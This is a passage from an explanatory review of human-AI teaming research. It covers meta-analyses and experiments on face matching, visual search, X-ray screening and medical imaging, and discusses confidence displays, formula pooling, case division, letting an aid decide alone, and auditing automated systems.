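For every result, the review's baseline was whichever team member did better on average in that experiment. In the dot experiments, Bartlett and McCarley instead compared each participant's aided performance with the better of that participant alone and the aid alone. The review's baseline is somewhat easier for teams to beat. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, and half the participants are right 70% of the time and the other half 86%. The participants average 78%, so the review's baseline would be the aid's 80%. Choosing the better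 member separately for each participant would give an average baseline of 83%.

Even so, teams fell short by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.39. If people's test scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this is a loss of 2.3 points. The estimated loss stayed between 0.19 and 0.28 standard deviations when any single result, experiment or paper was left out.

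The statistical tests showed no sign that journals had favoured results in either direction for this comparison. They did show such signs for the comparison with people alone, so the reported benefit of 0.64 over unaided people may be too high.

The results varied widely, and about 98% of the variation came from real differences between experiments and conditions rather than chance in who took part. The average loss is therefore a poor prediction for any particular workplace. In the face-matching experiments, for instance, the teams scored between 0.4 and 2.0 standard deviations below the aid in d′, and most of these gaps were larger than the review's average loss of 0.54 for teams in which the AI was better than the human.

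### Decisions, creative work and the stronger partner

Teams lost 0.27 in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 in creation tasks, where they produce something open-ended such as a text or an image. The difference between the two was significant, but the gain itself could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results and its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48. Signal detection tasks are decision tasks, so the −0.27 is the more relevant figure here.

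Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work lets people supply the ideas while the AI fills in routine parts. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each make the whole decision, and the person then has to choose between the two answers. Only three experiments divided a task into separate parts in advance. Teams in those experiments gained 0.22 on average, but the interval from −0.42 to 0.87 is too wide to show whether this arrangement works.

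Which member was stronger made an even larger difference. To explain it, the review describes an experiment that used the same procedure for several tasks, with an equally accurate AI in each:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this for the two tasks in the table. It assumes that the person's and the AI's errors were independent, and that the team was wrong whenever both members would have been. With the reviews, exactly one member would be right in 48% of cases. The team picked the right one in about 60% of those cases, compared with 69% if it had always sided with the AI. With the birds, exactly one member would be right in 36%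 of cases. The team picked the right one in about 86% of those, compared with only 61% if it had always sided with the person.

The bird identifiers therefore seem to have had a good idea of when they were wrong. Some participants also saw a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of case, which may have helped them.

But the general pattern doesn't require people to judge advice better when they are stronger. The earlier calculation with fixed cutoffs showed that a person who uses two aids in the same way can beat the less accurate one and fall short of the more accurate one.

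### The follow-up with generative AI

The later *AutoAnalysis* by Vaccaro and colleagues used almost entirely different experiments, but the same researchers designed it, so it isn't an independent check of their approach. Its average loss across 54 experiments was 0.35, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. Removing eight experiments with unusual results reduced the loss to 0.20.

In the newer experiments, AI alone outperformed people by a wide margin on decision tasks, while the two did about equally well on creation tasks. Teams may do worse on decision tasks than on creation tasks partly because the AI is usually better than people at making the decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed each factor separately, so their results can't show how much each one contributes.

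Teams did better in experiments that divided the work between the person and the AI (p = 0.031). This is a reason to test such arrangements, but it is weak evidence that they help, because the researchers examined many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Teams that beat the aid

A team can easily outscore a poor aid without benefiting from it. In two of their experiments, Carragher and Hancock also gave some people an aid that was right on only 55% of pairs and had a d′ of 0.24. In the first experiment, participants had a d′ of 1.51 alone and 1.43 with the aid. The aid neither helped nor clearly harmed them, even when they had not been told how inaccurate it was.

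Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) report another exception in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*. They showed people cloudy grey images containing ten letter-like shapes and asked whether one was a perfect T. The others looked like Ts with an off-centre crossbar. People working alone were right 80% of the time. In the second experiment, a simulated AI drew a blue box around any shape it classified as a T. The teams were right between 87% and 97% of the time, and every group scored higher than its aid's stated accuracy.

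The stated accuracy is misleading here for the same reason as in the airport study. In a third of the aid's errors, the image contained a T but the box was around the wrong shape. Anyone who answered "present" whenever there was a box would have been right on those images. The middle column of the next table gives the score for always doing this, calculated from the number of errors of each kind.

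| Stated accuracy of the aid | Answering "present" whenever there is a box | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 87% |
| 60% | 73% | 88% |
| 70% | 80% | 91% |
| 80% | 87% | 93% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% |

The teams still beat most of the aids, but their lead shrinks from 20 points with the worst aid to nothing with the best. The comparison with people working alone is also uncertain, because everyone in the aided groups needed a qualification for consistently good work on the recruitment website and the unaided group did not. The aided groups may have scored higher partly because they were more careful workers.

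The third experiment avoids both problems in most of its conditions. Matzen and colleagues recruited ordinary workers and varied which errors the aid made. The columns show team accuracy for aids with a stated accuracy of 70%, 80% and 90%.

| The aid's errors | 70% aid | 80% aid | 90% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All false alarms | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| Two thirds false alarms, one third misses | 82% | 90% | 95% |
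| Half false alarms, half misses | 85% | 86% | 92% |
| One third false alarms, two thirds misses | 85% | 88% | 92% |
| All misses | 83% | 86% | 92% |
| All misplaced boxes | 87% | 93% | 94% |

In each of the first five rows, someone who always copied the aid would score the aid's stated accuracy, and the team scored higher than that. With the 80% aid, the team also beat the unaided group, which was about as accurate as the aid. Theory predicts a large gain from teamwork when the person and the aid are about equally accurate.

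The teams' lead of two to five points over the 90% aid is less certain. Matzen and colleagues excluded 51 people from this experiment because they were right less than 60% of the time. Many were probably clicking at random, which is a good reason to exclude them. But if they were spread evenly across the conditions and scored about 50%, including them would lower each average by about three points. The teams would then be roughly level with the 90% aid, though still clearly ahead of the 80% one.

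In the last row, the teams did worse than the aid alone. Someone who answered "present" whenever there was a box would have scored 100%, because every boxed image contained a T. Participants checked the box, saw that the shape inside was wrong, and often answered "absent" without finding the real T elsewhere. That was a sensible way to use the box as a pointer, but it led them to override some of the aid's correct yes-or-no answers.

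### Why a box can help more than a verdict

A box around the wrong shape is easy to check because the person only has to see whether that one shape's crossbar is centred. If the aid's only errors are false alarms, someone who checks every box and accepts every unmarked image will never be wrong. Most participants in that condition came close to this, although some accepted boxes without checking them.

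The message "Computer says: same" doesn't show a face matcher where to look, as a box does. They still have to judge the same two faces with the same limited ability, then decide whether to trust their own judgment or the aid's. The contingent criterion model describes this situation well because it assumes that the aid changes only the person's cutoff. A box also changes how well the person can see the evidence, because they can look closely at one shape instead of searching through ten.

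The aid's boxes don't help people find targets that the aid has missed. People working alone found about 74% of the Ts. In the second experiment, people using the aid found fewer than 70% of the Ts it had missed, even though these participants had been more carefully selected. In a later experiment, people found more of the missed Ts when the instructions stressed getting the empty images right, apparently because they searched unmarked images for longer.

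A team can be more accurate than its aid and still show clear signs of automation bias. People checked the aid's answers less when it was more accurate. In the second experiment, they caught nearly all its false alarms when it was 50% accurate, but significantly fewer when it was 95% accurate. Those who overestimated the 50% aid's accuracy were right on 67% of the images it got wrong, compared with 85% for those who judged its accuracy correctly.

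### Marks on medical images

Aids that mark suspicious areas on a scan work much like the boxes in this experiment, and they seem to have a similar weakness. Matzen and colleagues cite several studies of computer-aided detection, in which software marks possible cancers on images such as mammograms. Accurate marks improved people's performance, but people were very likely to miss targets that the software failed to mark.

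Setting the software to mark more areas, so that it makes more false alarms and fewer misses, may help doctors less than this suggests, because they can't dismiss a marked shadow as easily as an off-centre T. Deciding whether the shadow is cancer may be the hardest part of the job, and a mark doesn't make that easier. In the lung scan study that In-Mind cites, the AI was much more accurate than experienced radiologists, so many of them would probably have rejected correct marks.

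False alarms also take time to check. Matzen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people monitored a system while doing a second task. Participants performed worse with an aid that raised many false alarms than with one that missed many faults, and they made more mistakes with the first aid even when its alarms were correct.

Overall accuracy may not be the right measure in medicine. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it can make sense to keep a person involved even if that lowers the team's average accuracy, when the person prevents rare, very serious errors. To find out whether a doctor prevents such errors, a hospital would have to compare the doctor, the AI and the team on the same scans and count the serious errors separately.

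## What has been tried to close the gap

Most attempts to close the gap give people better information and leave the final decision to them. Others use a formula to combine the person's and the aid's judgments, split the cases between them, or let the aid decide alone. In Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), feedback after every answer raised people's performance nearly to that of a good aid, but radiologists and screeners often learn the correct answer much later or not at all.

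### Showing how sure the aid is

Showing how sure an aid is gives people a reason to follow it more closely on some cases than on others, which could reduce both under-reliance and badly chosen overrides. Confidence ratings made no visible difference in Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 experiments, but a rating such as "Orange 2.14" means little to most people.

Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested other cue formats with the same dot task and a 93% reliable aid. Two experiments compared the raw rating with a confidence rating and with a likelihood ratio, such as 39:1. A third presented the aid's confidence in words, either alone or with a spatial display. Performance was similar with every format and matched the predictions of some of the least efficient models. Hard-to-read ratings were probably not the main problem, because performance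 did not improve even with a likelihood ratio, the number an ideal user would weigh against their own evidence.

Earlier research on graded alarms had mixed results. Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, reviews studies in which graded alarms led to more accurate decisions in a cockpit task and better driving in a simulator. In another study, a graded alarm helped only when the aid was prone to false alarms rather than misses, and some studies found no benefit.

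In Swanson's own experiment, 115 students looked for an odd shape among five, either alone or with one of four aids. All the aids had a d′ of 2, but three gave no verdict when their evidence was close to the middle. These graded aids did not improve performance significantly more than the binary one (p = 0.15). But assuming independent errors, a person as sensitive as the aid could at best be right 90.3% of the time with the binary aid and 90.1% to 91.2% with the graded ones. With 23 people in each group, the experiment could hardly have detected such a small difference.

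*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) points out that in some of the studies favouring graded alarms, people were also doing a second task. A graded alarm can then help them decide which task needs their attention, even if it doesn't improve how they combine its advice with their own evidence.

In the paper's own experiment, 131 students had only one task, which was to choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated aid recommended a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students agreed less often with the less confident advice, but overall they were no better than the others at telling right advice from wrong. The less confident advice was still right 60% of the time, so by rejecting it more often they gave up right answers as well as avoiding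 errors. A confidence display did help pilots in an older study of icing conditions, but the low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could gain simply by rejecting it.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, cite two studies in which better calibrated confidence scores did not lead to better decisions. In one, people tended to do better when the scores were skewed. Skewed scores could help by compensating for people who adjust too little. Someone who shifts their cutoff only half as far as they should would behave ideally if the dot-task aid displayed odds of 196 to 1 instead of its true 14 to 1. But exaggerating the odds would deceive people, and would probably stop working once they noticed.

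The type of reliability figure people get also matters. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, had 60 students use an automated aid to look for threats in drone images while steering the drones. Students who knew the aid's hit and correct rejection rates relied on it less appropriately, and scored lower, than those who knew how often it was right overall or how often its alerts and silences were right. Hit and correct rejection rates alone don't show how often an alert is right, because that also depends on how rare threats are, which people find hard to take into account.

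### Graded alarms in subway screening

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, found that a graded alarm can make a team perform worse. Eighteen graduate students searched X-ray images of bags for items such as knives and guns, which were in 30% of the bags. The aid was right 70% of the time for six students, 80% for another six and 90% for the other six. Each student judged 100 bags with a binary alarm ("Danger" or "Safe") and 100 with a graded alarm, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain verdicts.

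With the binary alarm, the teams' d′ was higher than the aid's at every reliability level, by about 70%, 41% and 11%. With the graded alarm at 90% reliability, the teams' d′ was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone and about 2.84 for the same people with the binary alarm. Participants could have turned the graded alarm into the binary one by treating "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion when the aid was nearly always right.

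The groups were very small, and the published variances imply a standard error of about 0.23 for each average. The graded team's shortfall of 0.69 is three times that, so it is probably not due to chance. The binary team's lead of 0.28 over the 90% aid could easily be due to chance.

The exclusions make that lead even less certain. Zhou dropped one participant for being less accurate than the aid, reasoning that he must have misunderstood or ignored the instructions. Zhou does not explain why two more of the 21 recruits are missing from the analysis. If the 90% group lost one person, and that person had a d′ of about 0.9, including their score would have eliminated the binary team's lead.

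Zhou also cannot have applied the rule to every block. With signals on 30% of trials, a d′ of 1.87 allows an accuracy of at most about 85%, so at least one participant who scored below the aid's 90% with the graded alarm must have stayed in the analysis.

The aid also put a red frame around any item it detected. As with the boxes in the search for Ts, the frame makes false alarms easier to check, which may be why the binary teams did so well. Both alarms had the frame, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. A larger experiment would have to replicate that difference before designers could use it to choose an alarm.

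### Describing the aid's weak spots

People can beat an aid only if their overrides correct more errors than they introduce, so knowing which kinds of case the aid handles badly should help. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* with 225 online workers, who judged hotel reviews, satellite images or birds. (The 2024 review took its contrast between fake reviews and birds from this experiment.) Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and others saw the answers plus a note when the AI tended to be wrong, for example that it was 20% accurate on this type of case.

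The researchers made up the AI's answers. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 cases of one difficult kind and 1 of 5 of another. Its overall accuracy was 73%, although participants read that it was 90%.

In the review task, the AI did badly on very short reviews and on those with many exclamation marks. Each review was either genuine or fake, so someone could have answered 26 of 30 (87%) correctly without reading any, by reversing the AI's answer whenever a note appeared and copying it otherwise. People who saw the notes scored about 14 percentage points higher than people working alone, but still below the AI's 73%.

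Their improvement came from following the AI more on ordinary reviews. They did no better on the reviews that carried a note, probably because they didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was likely to be wrong. They did significantly better than people working alone, but not significantly better than people who saw the AI's answers without notes. Their accuracy rose by about 0.6 points with each review, so they may have needed more practice.

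The notes were more useful for birds. People who saw only the AI's answers confused two kinds of woodpecker that people working alone could tell apart, and the notes prevented this. With the notes, the team outperformed both the person and the AI working alone. But people were better than this AI at identifying birds, so the result is weak evidence about teams in which the AI is the more accurate member. On the satellite images, people working alone were right about 90% of the time, and neither the AI nor the notes changed overall accuracy.

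*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested explanations of individual recommendations. In half of the missions, a display showed which environmental factors the aid had considered and how they had changed its scores. The aid erred by missing a factor or miscalculating its effect, so its errors were visible in the display. The explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, raising their d′ for that distinction by about a third of a standard deviation.

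All of the improvement came from people accepting more of the aid's correct advice; the explanations didn't help them catch more of its errors. This could still help when the aid is highly accurate, because a team does worse than its aid only by overruling correct verdicts. The experiment compared people with and without explanations, so it doesn't show whether the teams outperformed the aid alone.

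Cabrera and colleagues cite studies in which other explanations made people rely more on an AI whether it was right or wrong, and made the team perform worse than the person or the AI alone. One difference may be whether people can check what they see. In the vehicle task, they could compare the display with the map and notice a missing factor, but a radiologist can't check a mark on a scan as easily.

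### Combining the answers by formula

If people weigh advice badly, a computer can do the weighing. The person judges the case, the aid produces a probability, and a formula combines the two using a record of the person's past errors. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a method that, for a yes-or-no task, comes down to this:

odds of a signal = aid's odds × P(person's answer | signal) / P(person's answer | noise)

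A person with a d′ of 2 and a cutoff in the middle answers "blue" to 16% of orange images and 84% of blue ones. If this person answers "blue" and the aid gives a 70% chance of orange, the odds of orange are 0.70/0.30 × 0.16/0.84, or about 0.44, so the pooled answer is "blue". If the aid instead gives a 90% chance of orange, the odds are about 1.7 and the pooled answer is "orange".

For the dot-task pair, pooling gives the same answers as the simple rule that participants missed, which is to let the person decide whenever the aid's rating is low. Pooling would therefore be right 95.6% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the aid alone. This gain requires the aid to supply a probability. If the aid gave only a verdict, the pooled answer would always match the aid's, because the odds of being right are 14 to 1 for the aid and only about 5 to 1 for the person.

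The formula also assumes that the person and the aid err independently. If they read the same evidence, the formula counts it twice. Suppose an AI has extracted everything a scan can reveal and correctly puts the chance of a tumour at 70%. If a radiologist with an 84% hit rate and a 16% false alarm rate reads the same scan and answers "tumour", the formula raises the chance to 92%, even though the answer adds no information. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that pooling distorts the probabilities of such an ideal AI whenever the person's answers are informative.

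They also prove that pooling can preserve the aid's calibration but generally not the person's, because the person passes on only a yes-or-no answer. For example, a doctor may know that a disease is 95% likely in one group of patients and 60% likely in another group of the same size. If she answers "disease" for both and the aid can't tell the groups apart, every patient gets the same pooled probability, which may be correct on average but is wrong for each group. It could still lead to the right yes-or-no answer, so the proofs don't show that pooling reduces accuracy. The error matters more when a decision, such as whether to do a biopsy, depends on the exact risk.

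Nalisnick and colleagues combined people's labels for photographs with the output of an image classifier, and varied how well calibrated the classifier was. The best calibrated version never gave the best combined predictions for the photographs, but it did in a test on skin lesions, where the classifier saw the image and a simulated doctor saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. This fits the theory, since the classifier and the simulated doctor had different information.

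### Dividing the cases

Pooling still requires the person to examine every case. In online moderation, a model often removes obvious violations by itself and leaves the ambiguous posts to people. In-Mind proposes similar arrangements for other work, in which an AI decides the cases where it is confident and the person tends to struggle, and passes the rest to the person.

Suppose that an aid is right on 97% of ordinary cases but only 70% of unusual ones, and a person is right on 85% of both. Out of 1,000 cases, 200 are unusual:

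| Who decides | Ordinary cases right | Unusual cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid decides all | 776 | 140 | 916 |
| Person decides all | 680 | 170 | 850 |
| Aid decides ordinary cases, person decides unusual ones | 776 | 170 | 946 |

The team gets 30 more answers right than the aid alone, and nobody has to weigh one opinion against another. But the gain depends on sending the unusual cases to the person. If the person received a random 200 cases, the team would get only about 903 right, fewer than the aid alone. The team beats the aid only if more than about 44% of the person's cases are unusual.

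Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the system assigning the cases must be able to tell which ones each member is better at. This may be impossible if the person has information that the system lacks. Suppose an AI reads 80% of scans correctly, while a doctor reads 95% correctly for patients she knows and 55% for the rest. If she knows half the patients, she averages 75%, so a system that can't tell which patients she knows will give every scan to the AI. If she read the scans of patients she knows and the AI read the rest, the team would be right 87.5% of the time. She could choose her own cases, but participants in the face-matching study of trust were poor judges of how well they had done.

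In one mode of Zhou's experiment, the display hid the bags that the aid judged safe, and the person checked the rest. With the 90% aid, three of the 30 forbidden items in every 100 bags would pass unseen. If the person judged every remaining bag correctly, dismissing all seven false alarms, the team would be right on 97 of the 100 bags. With the 70% aid, nine items would pass unseen, which participants called unacceptable. Participants with the 90% aid gave this mode the highest trust ratings. Zhou left the mode out of the d′ analysis, so the study doesn't show how well it worked.

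### Letting the aid decide alone

When the aid is clearly better than the person, letting it decide alone removes the shortfall by definition. In the face-matching study with the 95% aid, the teams made about 87 errors per 1,000 pairs, while the aid alone would have made 50. The case for doing this gets stronger as aids improve, since people in *Leaving money on the table* fell furthest below the optimum with the most reliable aid.

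In-Mind rejects this solution as impractical and often ethically unacceptable, and because it gives up anything a person could add. With the dot-task aid, a person could add up to three percentage points. That gain is worth having, but pooling could capture most of it without giving the person the final say.

Accountability is a more serious objection. Söffker and Shyshova treat who should make the final decision as a moral and legal question as well as one of reliability. Someone should be able to answer for a missed cancer, and a machine can't. But a doctor who approves the machine's verdicts without being able to judge them provides little accountability either. A hospital could answer for the aid it chose and tested, much as it answers for its laboratory tests. Patients may still want a person who can listen to an objection and reconsider their case, and accuracy figures don't measure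 that.

A person may also help when the aid is used on unfamiliar cases. Suppose a new kind of forgery reduces the face-matching aid's accuracy from 95% to 50%, but the team's only from 91.3% to 75%. The team would then be more accurate overall if such forgeries made up more than about 13% of all pairs. If they were rarer, having a person decide every case would reduce overall accuracy, though one missed forgery might matter more than several needless checks.

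The fact that one kind of error is worse than the other can justify keeping the person only if the person reduces the worse kind. People in the dot task reduced neither misses nor false alarms. Where misses are the main concern, lowering the aid's cutoff for reporting a signal may work better than adding a reviewer.

The law may require human involvement even where the automation is more accurate alone. According to In-Mind, the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk uses of AI, so an employer covered by that duty can't simply remove people from the process. A general duty of oversight doesn't necessarily require a person to decide every case, however. That depends on the exact legal requirement.

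A person who reviews every case can overrule the automation when it is right. Someone who audits the system, or has the power to stop it, does not change individual verdicts but looks for signs that the system has become unreliable overall. For example, an auditor might check 200 cases a month from a system that is normally right 95% of the time, and stop it after finding 17 or more errors. This rule would stop a system that was still 95% accurate in about one audit in 40, but would almost always catch a fall in accuracy to 85%.

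The audit works only if the auditor can find out the truth about those 200 cases, and it can't undo harm from earlier errors. It could also miss a failure on a rare kind of case, since a kind that makes up 1% of cases would appear only about twice in the sample. Checking extra cases of that kind would help, but only if the auditor already suspects a problem there.
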